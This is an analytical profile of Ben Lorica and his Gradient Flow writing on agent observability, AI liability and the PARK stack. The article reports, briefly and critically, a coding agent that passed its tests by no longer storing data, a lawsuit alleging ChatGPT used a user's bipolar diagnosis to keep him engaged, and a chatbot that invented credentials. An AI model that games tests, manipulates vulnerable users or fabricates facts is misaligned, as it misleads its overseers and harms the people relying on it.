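Since leaving O'Reilly, Lorica has chaired events that other organisations run. Gradient Flow's *Disclosure*, updated in August 2026, lists him as co-chair of the AI Conference and the Agent Conference, and as Strategic Content Chair for AI at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The AI Conference's *Shaping the future of AI* confirms the first role, listing him as program chair and Shon Burton as founder and producer. Lorica's own account is the only source for the other two roles.

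An older, undated biography, Gradient Flow's *About*, has a longer list. Besides the AI Conference, it includes the NLP Summit (on language technology), Databricks' Data+AI Summit, K1st World and the Ray Summit. Ray is open-source software for spreading AI computation over many machines, and Anyscale, which Ray's creators founded, organises the summit. The August 2026 disclosure lists none of these four among his current posts, so he has probably given them up, though neither page gives an end date.

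The AI Conference advertised more than 120 speakers for its 2026 edition, including Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, and Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the inner workings of language models at Anthropic. The conference and The Data Exchange podcast still draw on some of the same people. Ameisen had been a podcast guest the previous November, and Jure Leskovec of Kumo AI, another conference speaker, had been one in December. Strata had given ethics a separate day in 2019, while the 2026 AI Conference combined governance, ethics and societal impact with frontier research in one track, "AI Frontiers". The next edition is due in San Francisco on 12–14 October 2027.

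## Gradient Flow, advisory roles and views on AI governance

Lorica probably left O'Reilly between November 2019 and February 2020, around the time he moved from its podcast to The Data Exchange. Gradient Flow gives no founding date, but its 2020 survey on language technology shows that the business existed by then.

### The newsletter and how it earns money

Gradient Flow's newsletter began as a short digest. Issue 18 had 640 words, opened with a proverb and pointed readers to the latest podcast episode. Recent issues are essays, usually about what it takes to run AI systems inside a company. In autumn 2026, at least some of them came out a week apart.

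Gradient Flow's *Newsletter* page includes comments from readers but no subscriber count. One comment recommends the newsletter to people who had enjoyed O'Reilly's data newsletter, so some of Lorica's old audience probably followed him. He recruited respondents for the 2025 governance survey partly through the newsletter, and many were technical leaders, so some of its readers may be too.

Lorica has several sources of income but does not publish how much comes from each. He asks readers to become paying supporters, and Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists Gradient Flow as accepting sponsors. Companies can also sponsor research, as Pacific AI did with the governance survey, and the Gradient Flow site offers consulting. According to Anadiotis, Lorica also works with venture capital firms, start-ups and larger companies, and by 2022 he had written two articles on data and AI trends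 with Assaf Araki of Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm.

### Observability before deployment

Much of Lorica's recent writing is about AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by searching databases, running code or using other tools. In Gradient Flow's *Beyond Black Boxes*, from around the end of 2025, he calls observability "a production prerequisite". Observability here means keeping records that are good enough to work out what an agent did and why.

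The basic record is a trace, a step-by-step log of a single run. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer. An ordinary log might show only that the payment went through without an error. A trace would show that the agent had looked up the wrong account two steps earlier, so the engineers would know to fix the lookup, not the payment system.

Lorica wants companies to check agents at several points:

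- Before launch, they run the agent on prepared cases, which catches changes that are plainly broken.
- After launch, they measure how it performs with real users and compare that with business results, such as support tickets resolved.
- While it is running, they look for unusual behaviour and send doubtful cases to a person.

Software can check firm rules, and a second language model can grade vaguer qualities such as whether the agent took a sensible route. People then review the runs that score badly. Lorica also wants legal and risk staff to help define what counts as a failure. He expects a lack of such records to block more and more deployments in regulated industries.

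In Gradient Flow's *Agent Optimization*, Lorica explains that testing in advance misses many problems, such as lost context and weak verification, because they often appear only when a team runs the whole process repeatedly. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20), though a team that tested the steps separately would think it was nearly perfect.

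The engineering argument is sound. Lorica's claim that enterprises are "unwilling to trust black-box agents" is weaker because he gives no figures for it. He also overlooks the privacy risk of detailed traces. A trace may contain whatever a customer typed and whatever the agent looked up, so a company that records everything creates a new store of private data to protect.

Lorica's exception for coding assistants now looks doubtful. He wrote that they may sometimes need less custom monitoring because compilers and test suites already give them feedback. In autumn 2026 he retold a story from Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale, about a coding agent that passed its tests after making a simple database roughly six times faster by no longer storing the data.

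A week later Lorica wrote about his conversation with Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, and suggested that proofs could speed up AI coding. But a proof would have caught the empty database only if the specification had required the database to keep its data. A test for that requirement would have caught it too.

Lorica is similarly sceptical of common assumptions about how to build agents. In *Why smarter agent architecture does not always improve results* (Gradient Flow, 2026), he discusses an experiment on AGENTS.md files, which give coding agents written guidance about a project. Automatically generated files lowered the agents' success rate and raised running costs by more than 20%, while files written by developers helped only modestly. Lorica advises testing each new component on the company's own tasks and keeping it only if results improve. He adds that components affect one another,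 so a team also needs to know which combinations are worth testing.

### Liability and regulation

Lorica's earlier comments on AI risk were about bias and privacy. In EM360Tech's *Ask the Expert*, an interview from his O'Reilly years, he explained how bias gets into AI systems and said that "move fast and break things" had to change. He has since become more enthusiastic about speed. In Gradient Flow's *The PARK Stack Is Becoming the Standard for Production AI*, he describes fast iteration as a lasting competitive advantage for companies that evaluate their systems continuously. The two positions are compatible if evaluation catches bad changes quickly, but when checks happen after launch, some customers will still encounter failures before the company catches them.

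By 2026 he was writing more about legal liability. Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common* starts from three cases:

- A man in California is suing OpenAI. He argues that ChatGPT used his bipolar diagnosis, which he had disclosed, to keep him talking when it should have steered him towards help.
- A US federal court let a discrimination suit go ahead against Workday, which sells hiring software. The claim is that the software used medical leave and other indirect signals to screen out an older applicant with a disability.
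- A German court held a company responsible for its chatbot's invention of a doctor's credentials, reasoning that a chatbot is the business itself talking.

Lorica concludes that a system can pass its tests and still cause a company legal or reputational trouble. He argues that companies should therefore keep testing for these risks after launch, with a clear owner, as they do for reliability. The Workday case matters especially to software suppliers because it shows that the vendor of a hiring tool can be sued over it, as well as the employer that bought it.

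The cases are weaker evidence than Lorica suggests. By his account, only the German case ended in a finding of responsibility. He writes that every system had passed the tests its maker ran, but doesn't say what those tests were. He also says that a bias checklist isn't built to catch such failures, yet the Workday allegation is close to what a good bias audit looks for. An auditor could compare rejection rates by age and disability, then check whether medical leave explained any difference.

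His proposed remedy comes from a white paper by Luminos, whose chief executive, Andrew Burt, he had interviewed. In a typical test, a model answers one broad question, such as whether an advertisement is manipulative. Luminos would instead ask separate questions about specific tactics, such as a fake countdown timer, a hidden renewal fee or a bait-and-switch price. It would put the questions to more than one model and have legal and compliance experts set the standards. Lorica acknowledges that the paper contains no controlled study, but finds its reasoning "pretty convincing".

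Narrow questions do tell a product team what to fix. But Lorica also expects them to reduce false alarms, and that is far from automatic. If a company runs *k* independent tests on a harmless advertisement and each wrongly raises a flag with probability *f*, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 20 tests that are each wrong 2% of the time, a third of harmless advertisements would get at least one flag. To match a single broad test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each narrow test could be wrong only about 0.26% of the time. Narrow questions are probably easier to answer correctly, but a controlled study would have to measure whether they are that much easier.

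On regulation, Lorica mostly explains the rules and how to work within them. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance Cheat Sheet* (2025) condenses a paper by Amir Al-Maamari of the University of Passau. The EU sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones. The United States leaves most rules to separate agencies and the states, Britain relies on its existing sector regulators, and China directs policy centrally. The cheat sheet advises international companies to design for the strictest rules, often the EU's, and adjust elsewhere.

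The cheat sheet's one strong opinion is that Chinese companies can move faster and take more risks because they face lighter and clearer rules than American or European companies. This fits poorly with the rest of the page, which describes compulsory registration, security assessments and Chinese rules that may change with little notice.

Neither these newsletter pieces nor the description of the O'Reilly-era interview includes Lorica's view on catastrophic AI risk or the alignment of advanced systems.

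### The PARK stack

Lorica argues that PyTorch, AI models, Ray and Kubernetes are becoming the standard software stack, or layered set of programs, for building an AI platform. He calls this combination PARK.

In a 2026 article for O'Reilly, Dean Wampler traces the name to Lorica's "Trends Shaping the Future of AI Infrastructure" from November 2025. The date fits because Lorica drew his trends from that year's Ray Summit, which the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* dates to 3–5 November. The acronym was modelled on LAMP (Linux, Apache, MySQL and a programming language such as PHP), the free software behind many early websites.

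| Part | What it does | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | trains models and runs them on specialised chips | JAX, TensorFlow |
| AI models | supply the abilities of the application | no dominant choice |
| Ray | divides one job among many machines | Spark |
| Kubernetes | shares machines among many jobs | SLURM, cloud companies' own tools |

Robert Nishihara of Anyscale had described nearly the same stack five months earlier. Nishihara (2025), in *An Open Source Stack for AI Compute*, listed Kubernetes, Ray, PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. He used video moderation to show how the layers divide the work:

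1. Kubernetes obtains the machines and reserves some of them for the job.
2. Ray sends the decoding of the video to ordinary processors and the analysis to graphics processors (GPUs), and moves data between them.
3. PyTorch runs the models that examine pictures and sound, and vLLM runs the language model that reasons about the results.

If a GPU fails, Kubernetes takes it out of the pool and Ray repeats the lost work on another one. Ray tracks what the job is doing, while Kubernetes tracks only which machines it is using.

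In mid-2025, Lorica endorsed Nishihara's list as an emerging "de-facto standard" in Gradient Flow's *The “boring” truth about successful AI*. In the same issue, he wrote that some teams used Ray without Kubernetes or rented GPUs by the task, choosing according to their own needs "rather than following a single industry standard".

PARK replaced vLLM with "AI models", which improved the acronym but made the claim less informative, because every company that builds AI products uses AI models. PyTorch and Kubernetes were already the leading choices for their jobs. It remains to be shown that Ray has become standard too.

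Lorica's evidence for that comes largely from the Ray Summit. He lists 11 trends in AI infrastructure, ending with PARK itself, and attaches a "Ray tie-in" to each. For example, he says graphics processors are too expensive to leave idle and suggests sharing them through Anyscale's scheduling service. The trends may be real, but a conference for Ray users is a poor place to find out how many companies don't use Ray. A survey of O'Reilly's audience has the same sampling problem.

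He also shows a chart placing Ray in the top 1% of Python packages by downloads. The main Python index holds several hundred thousand packages, so the top 1% includes thousands.

The best evidence concerns post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of general data. Lorica writes that nearly every major open-source post-training framework uses Ray. Nishihara compared five popular ones, from organisations including ByteDance, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, and found that all five used it. But three of the five had instructions or scripts mainly for SLURM, so the comparison is much weaker evidence for Kubernetes, the K in PARK.

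Nishihara's company examples are also mixed, because the companies use the stack alongside a good deal of other software. Pinterest moved from Spark to Ray and cut one round of training-data experiments from 90 hours to 15. Uber uses Ray for training but still relies heavily on Spark, and Roblox uses Ray for batch processing but KServe to answer users' requests as they arrive.

In Gradient Flow's *What is the PARK Stack?*, Lorica describes PARK as the emerging standard only for companies that build their own platform, a limit missing from his headline. He says companies can instead extend their old data platforms or pay for access to someone else's models. He does not estimate how many companies build their own.

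Gradient Flow's *You Don't Need a Massive ML Team to Scale AI Affordably* adds the example of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion moved its search infrastructure to Ray but had no dedicated team to run it, so it paid Anyscale to do so. Lorica presents this as part of a trend towards avoiding dependence on a single vendor. Notion could move its Ray code elsewhere more easily than code written for a closed system, but it would first need to find another supplier or hire a team of its own.

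PARK also leaves a lot out. Wampler says users will need to add ways to manage data, coordinate agents and handle agents' memory. LAMP at least included a database. Kubernetes comes with tools for general logging, but PARK has no component for the detailed traces that Lorica considers essential before an agent goes into production.

### Who else uses the term

Lorica has ties to Ray, the project at the centre of his argument. Besides co-chairing the Ray Summit, he wrote a guide to its "must-attend" sessions with Jules Damji for Anyscale's blog in May 2023, according to Plushcap, which indexes company blogs. He may have learned a good deal about Ray from this work, and his ties don't make him wrong about it, but support from people without such ties should count for more than his own articles.

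Lorica's PARK stack has received some independent discussion, but less than it first appears. Wampler explains the stack in his own words and discusses its gaps, though he wrote for Lorica's former employer. The Linux Foundation's *PARK Stack* page groups PyTorch, Ray and Kubernetes under Lorica's acronym, but all three projects belong to the foundation or to organisations under it, and Lorica is the foundation's Strategic Content Chair for AI.

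Others have stayed with different lists. InfoQ's *KubeCon NA 2025* (2025) reports that Nishihara still presented Kubernetes, PyTorch, vLLM and Ray at a Kubernetes conference in November 2025. Cerulean Cloud's *JARK Stack for Gen AI on Kubernetes* promotes Jupyter, Argo, Ray and Kubernetes. Both lists include Ray and Kubernetes, which mildly supports Lorica's choice of components, though not his acronym. A survey of companies that build their own AI platforms, recruited without help from Anyscale or the Ray community, would test the idea properly, and Lorica has the experience to run one.

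### Advisory roles and disclosure

The Gradient Flow disclosure page lists 12 companies that Lorica used to advise: AimStack, Alluxio, Anodot, DeepScale, Determined AI, Faculty, Lattice Data, Luminos.Law, Metaphor Data, Pathmind, Unify and Visual Layer. He also advised a data-science centre at the University of Chicago and the Open Commons Consortium. Some of the companies worked on subjects he covers. For instance, Determined AI made software for training models, and Alluxio's software speeds up access to data.

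The page lists the companies he advises now separately from those he has invested in. Anyscale is not among the former clients, and no source shows whether Lorica has a financial interest in it today.

Databricks is also missing from the list of former clients, so the page doesn't show whether Lorica was ever its chief data scientist. His biography gives him that title only at O'Reilly, and Anadiotis may have confused the two jobs. Without a statement from Databricks or a dated page from the time, the Databricks title is best left out.

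Lorica says he served on the Defense Science Board's task force on generative AI. The board, a committee of outside experts, advises the US Department of Defense. He was also a member of the McKinsey Technology Council. He gives no dates for either position and doesn't describe what the task force did or what he contributed.

Lorica discloses many of his ties, but readers have to look for them. In his 2026 issue on liability, he recommends the Luminos white paper "in full" without mentioning that he used to advise Luminos.Law, a law firm that Burt co-founded. The notes to one of his earlier podcasts include this role. In the PARK article, he calls the Ray Summit his "favorite venue" for testing his ideas about Ray but leaves out that he has co-chaired it.

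Lorica was more open in 2025, when he recommended AI_dev, a conference in Amsterdam, to his newsletter readers and told them in the same paragraph that he was its program chair.
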